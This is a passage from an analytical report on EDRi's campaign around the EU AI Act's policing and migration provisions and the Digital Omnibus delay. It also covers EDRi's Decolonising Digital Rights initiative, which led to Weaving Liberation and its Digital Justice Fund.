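Campaigners gained the least on migration. The Act has no specific ban on profiling asylum seekers or on forecasts that border forces could use for pushbacks. The joint verdict was that none of the bans "meaningfully apply" to migration. This is a judgement about practical effect, since some bans, such as the one on social scoring, contain no exemption for border authorities.

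The high-risk list covers some migration systems but leaves out forecasting tools, fingerprint scanners and devices that identify people at close range. Chander and Smith had asked for handheld devices to be classed as high-risk. Police and migration authorities must register their high-risk systems only in a non-public part of the EU database. Under the Act as adopted, large EU migration databases such as Eurodac, which stores asylum seekers' fingerprints, did not have to comply until 2030.

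In the #ProtectNotSurveil interview, Chander, by then at Equinox, said that laws are so permissive towards police and migration authorities because Europe treats racialised people as a security threat. Governments may instead be protecting police powers regardless of whom they target, and the national security exemption fits both explanations equally well. The special treatment of migration authorities fits Chander's explanation better, since it mainly affects people who are not EU citizens.

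The coalition won some safeguards. Public authorities must assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it, and they must register its use publicly, except in policing and migration. But Amnesty International and the other contributors noted that the Act does not explicitly require authorities to prevent the harms found in these assessments, or to consult the people affected.

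### How much influence did EDRi have?

EDRi's *From ‘trustworthy AI’ to curtailing harmful uses* reports that several Commission staff said Article 5 would not exist without civil society campaigning. The passage doesn't name the staff, and EDRi has an interest in the claim.

Predictive policing is a better test, because the draft did not ban it and the final law partly did. Fair Trials, a criminal justice organisation, led the campaign from 2021 with EDRi and more than 50 other groups, according to its *Partial ban on predictive policing included in final EU AI Act*. The order of events is consistent with the campaign having influenced the law but does not prove it, since members of the European Parliament could have had their own reasons.

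Palmiotto (2025), in *The AI Act Roller Coaster*, traces the choices that strengthened or weakened the protection of rights as the text changed. *Beyond Code* (2024), a Geneva study of the AI Act and one other case, found that technical discussions and the dominance of private companies made it hard for civil society groups to take part. Lake's master's thesis (2026) compared responses to the Commission's 2020 consultation and found that the main disagreements cut across industry and civil society. This makes it harder to credit any provision to either group, or to a single network such as EDRi.

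### The Act in force, and the delay

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and the Commission published its guidelines on them two days later. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding.

In late 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law intended to simplify the rules for businesses. At a funders' briefing in February 2026, Ella Jakubowska, who leads EDRi's policy team, spoke about resisting the package. The European AI & Society Fund's invitation to the briefing, *Standing up for safeguards*, quotes a description of the package as "the most extraordinary reversal of digital rights in a generation".

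The part that amends the AI Act became law anyway and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It postpones the duties for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* confirms that these uses include law enforcement and border management. One official reason is that the technical standards were late. The first appeared only in October 2026, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

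The delay matters for EDRi's campaign because many of the uses it wanted to ban were classed as high-risk instead. Searches of recorded footage, emotion recognition at borders and many predictions about individual offenders are now neither banned nor subject to the high-risk duties, although data protection and discrimination law still apply.

The Omnibus also added a ninth ban to the eight in the original Act. The new ban, which took effect this month, covers AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Lawmakers can evidently extend Article 5 when they agree on a harm, but they did not use this opportunity to add bans on AI in policing or migration.

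EDRi continues to work on both areas, partly through #ProtectNotSurveil, whose core group has included its policy adviser Chloé Berthélémy. In the coalition's interview, Berthélémy's main concern was the reform of Eurodac, which will store the fingerprints of children as young as six and use facial recognition to speed up deportations. EDRi member Statewatch has looked at the EU's own police and border agencies. In *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report*, Statewatch director Chris Jones said that exemptions in the Act would severely limit people's ability to find out when these agencies use AI against them.

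## What did the Decolonising Digital Rights initiative do, and what came of it?

While EDRi campaigned on the AI Act, it also tried to change the digital rights field. From 2020 to 2023, EDRi and the Digital Freedom Fund led what they called a decolonising process, in which about 30 participants designed a programme to give marginalised communities more say over the field's money and priorities. A new body called Weaving Liberation took over the programme in 2024 and opened a grant fund in 2026.

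### Why representation was not enough

Nani Jansen Reventlow of the Digital Freedom Fund started the process. In her October speech *Decolonising Digital Rights*, Jansen Reventlow (2020) argued that digital rights groups concentrate on privacy and so miss other harms. Her examples included coronavirus tracing apps. In Britain, Open Rights Group, an EDRi member, had threatened legal action over the government's tracing system, and the government admitted that it had not properly assessed the privacy risks. But an app with perfect privacy would still exclude people who have no recent smartphone or reliable internet connection. She thought the field overlooked such people because its staff did not reflect European society, which made it a watchdog with "too many blind spots".

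Jansen Reventlow called "diversity and inclusion" a euphemism, because it brings people into a flawed system without changing who holds power there. A network that recruited more widely could hire a Roma lawyer, for example, while the same directors and funders kept choosing its campaigns.

Digital Freedom Fund's *Decolonising Digital Rights* defines a decolonising process as one that acknowledges that racism, sexism and other forms of oppression have roots in "a history of domination and colonisation". Laurence Meyer, the fund's racial and social justice lead, ran the process with Chander. In *Creating Conditions for a Decolonised Digital Rights Field*, Meyer and Chander (2021) described colonisation as occupying space, displacing people and extracting resources, and wanted the field to ask whether it did the same.

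The organisers gave different dates for the initiative's start, probably because they were counting from different stages. Jansen Reventlow said in 2020 that people had begun talking about the idea two years earlier, Meyer and Chander dated the joint work to 2019, and Digital Freedom Fund's *Decolonising the Digital Rights Field in Europe Programme* gives 2020. The idea came up at several of the fund's strategy meetings before the formal consultation began in March 2020.

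### From conversations to a draft

The organisers first spoke to activists outside the digital rights field, and from the summer also to digital rights groups and funders. By December 2020 they had held over 50 conversations, according to *Envisioning a Decolonised Digital Rights Field* (2020), by Jansen Reventlow and Claire Fernandez, who was EDRi's executive director. That December, 30 people met online and wrote imaginary news headlines for 2040, including one about a Silicon Valley Mausoleum.

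Participants at the fund's 2021 strategy meeting raised more practical concerns. They pointed out that for many communities the main digital rights problem is getting a device, or the electricity to run it. They also said that small grassroots groups often miss out on partnerships and funding bids because established organisations have more power.

The design phase began in June 2021, with 30 participants from roughly 24 organisations. They formed five working groups, on the field's programme of work, funding, how organisations run themselves, partnerships and public engagement. Each group had until the end of September to draft a theory of change, which sets out a goal, the obstacles to it and the steps that might overcome them.

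At a meeting on 11 and 12 October, many participants complained that the organisers were rushing them. One said, "we need to move at the pace of trust." Meyer and Chander (2021) largely accepted the criticism in *Decolonising Digital Rights*. Many participants had not attended the December meeting, the group had only met online, and the organisers admitted that their wish to "show impact" to funders had led them to put deadlines ahead of relationships. Some participants worried instead that people would lose interest if the group spent too long discussing its own process.

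After consulting each participant, the organisers moved the end of the design phase from June to December 2022. They added sessions on subjects such as trauma and the politics of funding, and planned in-person meetings. EDRi and Digital Freedom Fund's *Take it personal, and don´t* (2022) describes the first meeting, held in northern Italy in June 2022. Participants discussed reparations and alternative funding models, painted, swam, and held a ceremony to exorcise Napoleon's spirit from a ginkgo tree planted in his honour. One participant said it was the first meeting in a long time where they did not have to spend energy defending anti-racism.

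The final meeting took place over a week in Essaouira, Morocco, in December 2022. European citizens needed no visa or could request one online. Participants with African citizenship faced a long application wherever they lived, and some had to travel to a neighbouring country to apply. Some never received an answer and missed the meeting. The group had agreed a year earlier that visa rules could exclude people from in-person meetings.

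One evening the group walked out of a restaurant decorated with sculptures of Black boys as servants and of half-naked Black women. Staff and the French owner confronted them and made some racist and transphobic remarks. EDRi and Digital Freedom Fund's *Decolonising Digital Rights* (2023) explains that participants spent the last day recovering and planning a response instead of assembling the programme. The organisers first felt they had failed, but later decided the day had brought the group closer.

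### The April 2023 draft

In *Decolonising the Digital Rights Field in Europe*, Meyer and Chander (2023) put the group's ideas into an outline programme, which a drafting group reviewed. According to a footnote, the draft is the participants' collective work and "not a formal position of EDRi or DFF". EDRi therefore helped produce the proposals without committing to carry them out.

The draft divides shifting power into three elements:

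- **Healing and reparations** means material and symbolic repair for communities and lands that colonialism exploited, and care for the trauma it caused.
- **Imagining, transforming, changing** means experimenting with alternatives to present institutions and accepting that some will fail.
- **Redistribution of resources** means changing both who gets resources and who decides.

Meyer and Chander also proposed some initial indicators of whether power had shifted. These were shared decision-making, collective control over funding, ways to hold organisations accountable for oppression, and work directed by affected communities. Another was whether organisations pay marginalised staff for the emotional work and extra burden of changing those organisations. The last was a commitment to building power separately from "oppressive institutions".

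The main proposals were for new meetings, roles and services:

- An annual **digital anti-colonial summer school**, where racial, social and economic justice groups would set the agenda for digital rights work.
- A **justice manifesto**, which participants at the school would write for funders, policymakers and digital rights groups.
- A **learning and design lab**, where funders, grantees and community experts would test new ways of distributing money, from the application form to the end of a grant.
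- **Movement doulas**, paid people or organisations with experience in social justice who would connect those movements with digital rights groups. The name comes from the helpers who support women through childbirth.
- A **technical support coalition**, in which people with digital skills would help and train grassroots groups.

The draft also proposed research into the colonial roots of the foundations that fund digital rights, with recommendations on how they could pay reparations. It gave no costs or deadlines for these proposals. Digital rights groups usually choose a campaign and then invite others to sign, and the summer school would have reversed this.

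### Weaving Liberation and its money

After a consultation, the organisers presented the final programme, *A Vision for Digital Justice Organising in Europe*, in Brussels in October 2023. They also produced the Blueprint, a guide to the process for other groups.

Meyer and Chander had written that EDRi and the Digital Freedom Fund might not be the best leaders in the long term, and that organisations with long anti-colonial experience should take over. The handover that followed was more modest. In 2024 the Digital Freedom Fund set up Weaving Liberation within its own legal structure, and Meyer became a co-director. The fund's *Annual Report 2023* said Weaving Liberation would have separate staff, leadership and governance, while the fund would provide administration and accounting. This gave the new organisation a practical way to start, but it kept the work close to one of the bodies that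 had meant to step back.

Luminate and the Ford Foundation funded much of what came next. Luminate's *Digital Freedom Fund (DFF)* lists $268,800 for Weaving Liberation's meetings in 2023 and $400,000 for its Digital Justice Fund in 2025. Ford Foundation's *Core support to Weaving Liberation* lists another $200,000 for March 2025 to February 2027.

The Digital Justice Fund made its first call for applications in 2026. According to *Digital Justice Fund 2026*, a notice from the Turkish civil society support centre STGM, applicants must work mainly in Europe, have an average annual budget of no more than €500,000 and employ at most ten people. Unregistered groups can apply, but people affected by a group's work must help run the group. A "peer circle" of people close to the affected communities, many of whom have experienced the harms themselves, chooses the recipients.

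The fund does not appear to have published its awards, so it is not yet possible to say how much it has given or to whom. A forum post, *Join me this friday 29th of May 2026* (2026), gives some idea of the size of the grants. It describes an application on behalf of Open Source Design, a volunteer community with a yearly budget of about 10,000, for 30,000 to 45,000, presumably in euros. Luminate's $400,000 would pay for about ten grants of that size.

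*Distillations/Constellations #9*, a participant's newsletter, describes Weaving Liberation's first retreat, where about 60 people met in the mountains near Sarajevo. They attended grief circles, watched a documentary about feminist and anti-war activists from the former Yugoslavia, and discussed how short-term reforms can end up strengthening the police. The retreat served some of the summer school's purpose, but the newsletter does not mention a shared agenda for digital rights or a manifesto. It is unclear whether anyone has set up the funders' lab, the doulas or the technical support coalition.

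The clearest shift in power has been in the Digital Freedom Fund's litigation grants. *Transforming our grantmaking through participatory decision-making* (Vink, 2024) announced a trial in which an outside peer group would review applications for one type of grant, worth about a fifth of the fund's grant money. By November 2025, an outside group was making every decision, and it approved 13 grants worth €370,000 (Vink, 2025, *Winter 2025/2026 update on new grants*). In the next round, 13 of the recipients had never received money from the fund before (Digital Freedom Fund, 2026, *DFF funds 16 new legal actions for digital rights*).

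This meets one of the draft's indicators, collective control over funding. The decolonising process was not the only cause, since the fund began a separate review of its grants in 2022. But the two efforts overlapped, and Vink called Meyer's contribution to the grant reform instrumental.

### Changes inside EDRi

EDRi's clearest change is in its strategy for 2025 to 2030, which members adopted in Paris in May 2025. EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the network's first strategy with an explicit "cross-cutting decolonial lens". *The EDRi network adopts its 2025-2030 Strategy* (Fernandez, 2025) is more cautious, listing decolonial principles "among the multiple perspectives" that EDRi uses. Three quarters of members and affiliates gave feedback on the drafts, so the language has support beyond the Brussels office.

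The membership has changed less. EDRi had 47 members at the end of 2025, three more than in mid-2020, plus 12 affiliates and 9 observers. 7amleh, which defends Palestinian digital rights, joined as an observer in 2024, and the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance is an affiliate. But ENAR, PICUM and the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice, EDRi's partners on racism and migration, are not listed in any of these categories. They work with EDRi in coalitions, so they can influence a campaign but have no vote in EDRi's General Assembly.

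People from those organisations have had more influence. Alyna Smith, who wrote with Chander about migration and now works at Equinox, is vice-president of EDRi's board. Amber Sinha, who used to run the Centre for Internet and Society in India, became EDRi's executive director in December 2025. EDRi said he would bring a concern for justice and for Europe's role in the world.

Chander, who had led EDRi's side of the process, left the organisation. No job title on the April 2026 staff list mentions racial justice or decolonising, though titles don't reliably show what people work on. EDRi's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records training in allyship, or supporting colleagues from marginalised groups. In 2025 staff also discussed how EDRi could better support employees from minorities.

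EDRi also began making grants, and 16 members received them in 2025. Six of these grants, worth €6,000 to €10,000 each, were for strengthening organisations, including work on staff well-being and diversity. The scheme helps small digital rights groups, but it does little to move resources to communities outside the field because it is for members and close partners.

### Does the work live up to its name?

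The draft's reading list includes a paper that challenges the draft's own vocabulary, *Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor* (2012). In it, Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argue that decolonisation means returning land and life to Indigenous peoples, and that using the word for other social reforms can let people ease their guilt without giving anything up. Jansen Reventlow similarly feared that "decoloniality" would become a buzzword that people use but do not practise.

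Meyer and Chander did not answer Tuck and Yang directly. The closest they came was demanding material reparations, but the draft offered only research and recommendations on reparations, and no funder appears to have paid any. The initiative was not decolonisation by Tuck and Yang's definition, which is a good reason to doubt the name but does not make a fund run by affected communities less useful.

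Participants often described funding as the main barrier to radical work, and in one session they treated philanthropy "as the problem and not the solution". Weaving Liberation nevertheless relies on it. In the philanthropy magazine Alliance, Meyer argued that foundations should give money to justice groups and let them decide how to use it. A peer circle takes the choice of recipients away from donors, but donors still decide whether there is any money to distribute. Meyer also warned that "one two-year project" could not build the movement, yet all three grants from Luminate and Ford run for two years, and Ford's ends in February.

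Progress has been slow, with six years between the first consultations and the Digital Justice Fund's first call. Meyer and Chander argued in 2021 that the process had valuable results, such as trust, that lose their meaning when turned into data. That may be true of trust, but several of their own indicators are easy to check, such as who allocates funding and whether an organisation pays for extra work. Publishing the answers each year would make the programme much easier to judge. Meyer claimed one effect on the field, a "wider appetite to build bold visions", but gave no evidence that the process caused it.

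The process can also be judged by whether it helped anyone change the law. It ran alongside the AI Act negotiations, and Chander led EDRi's work on both, as the European AI & Society Fund noted. The draft programme does not propose any change to the Act, and its policy demands were to come later, in the manifesto. The process deliberately kept some distance from the legislation. Meyer complained that civil society was stuck "amending in the margins" of the technology companies' plans.

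Because of that choice, none of the Act's protections can be traced to the process. Its ideas have had more influence on how EDRi talks about migration. In 2024 EDRi campaigned against the Eurodac reform partly by linking the database to the colonial history of surveillance. The Digital Justice Fund may bring the programme closer to law-making, since its grants can pay for advocacy and strategic litigation.
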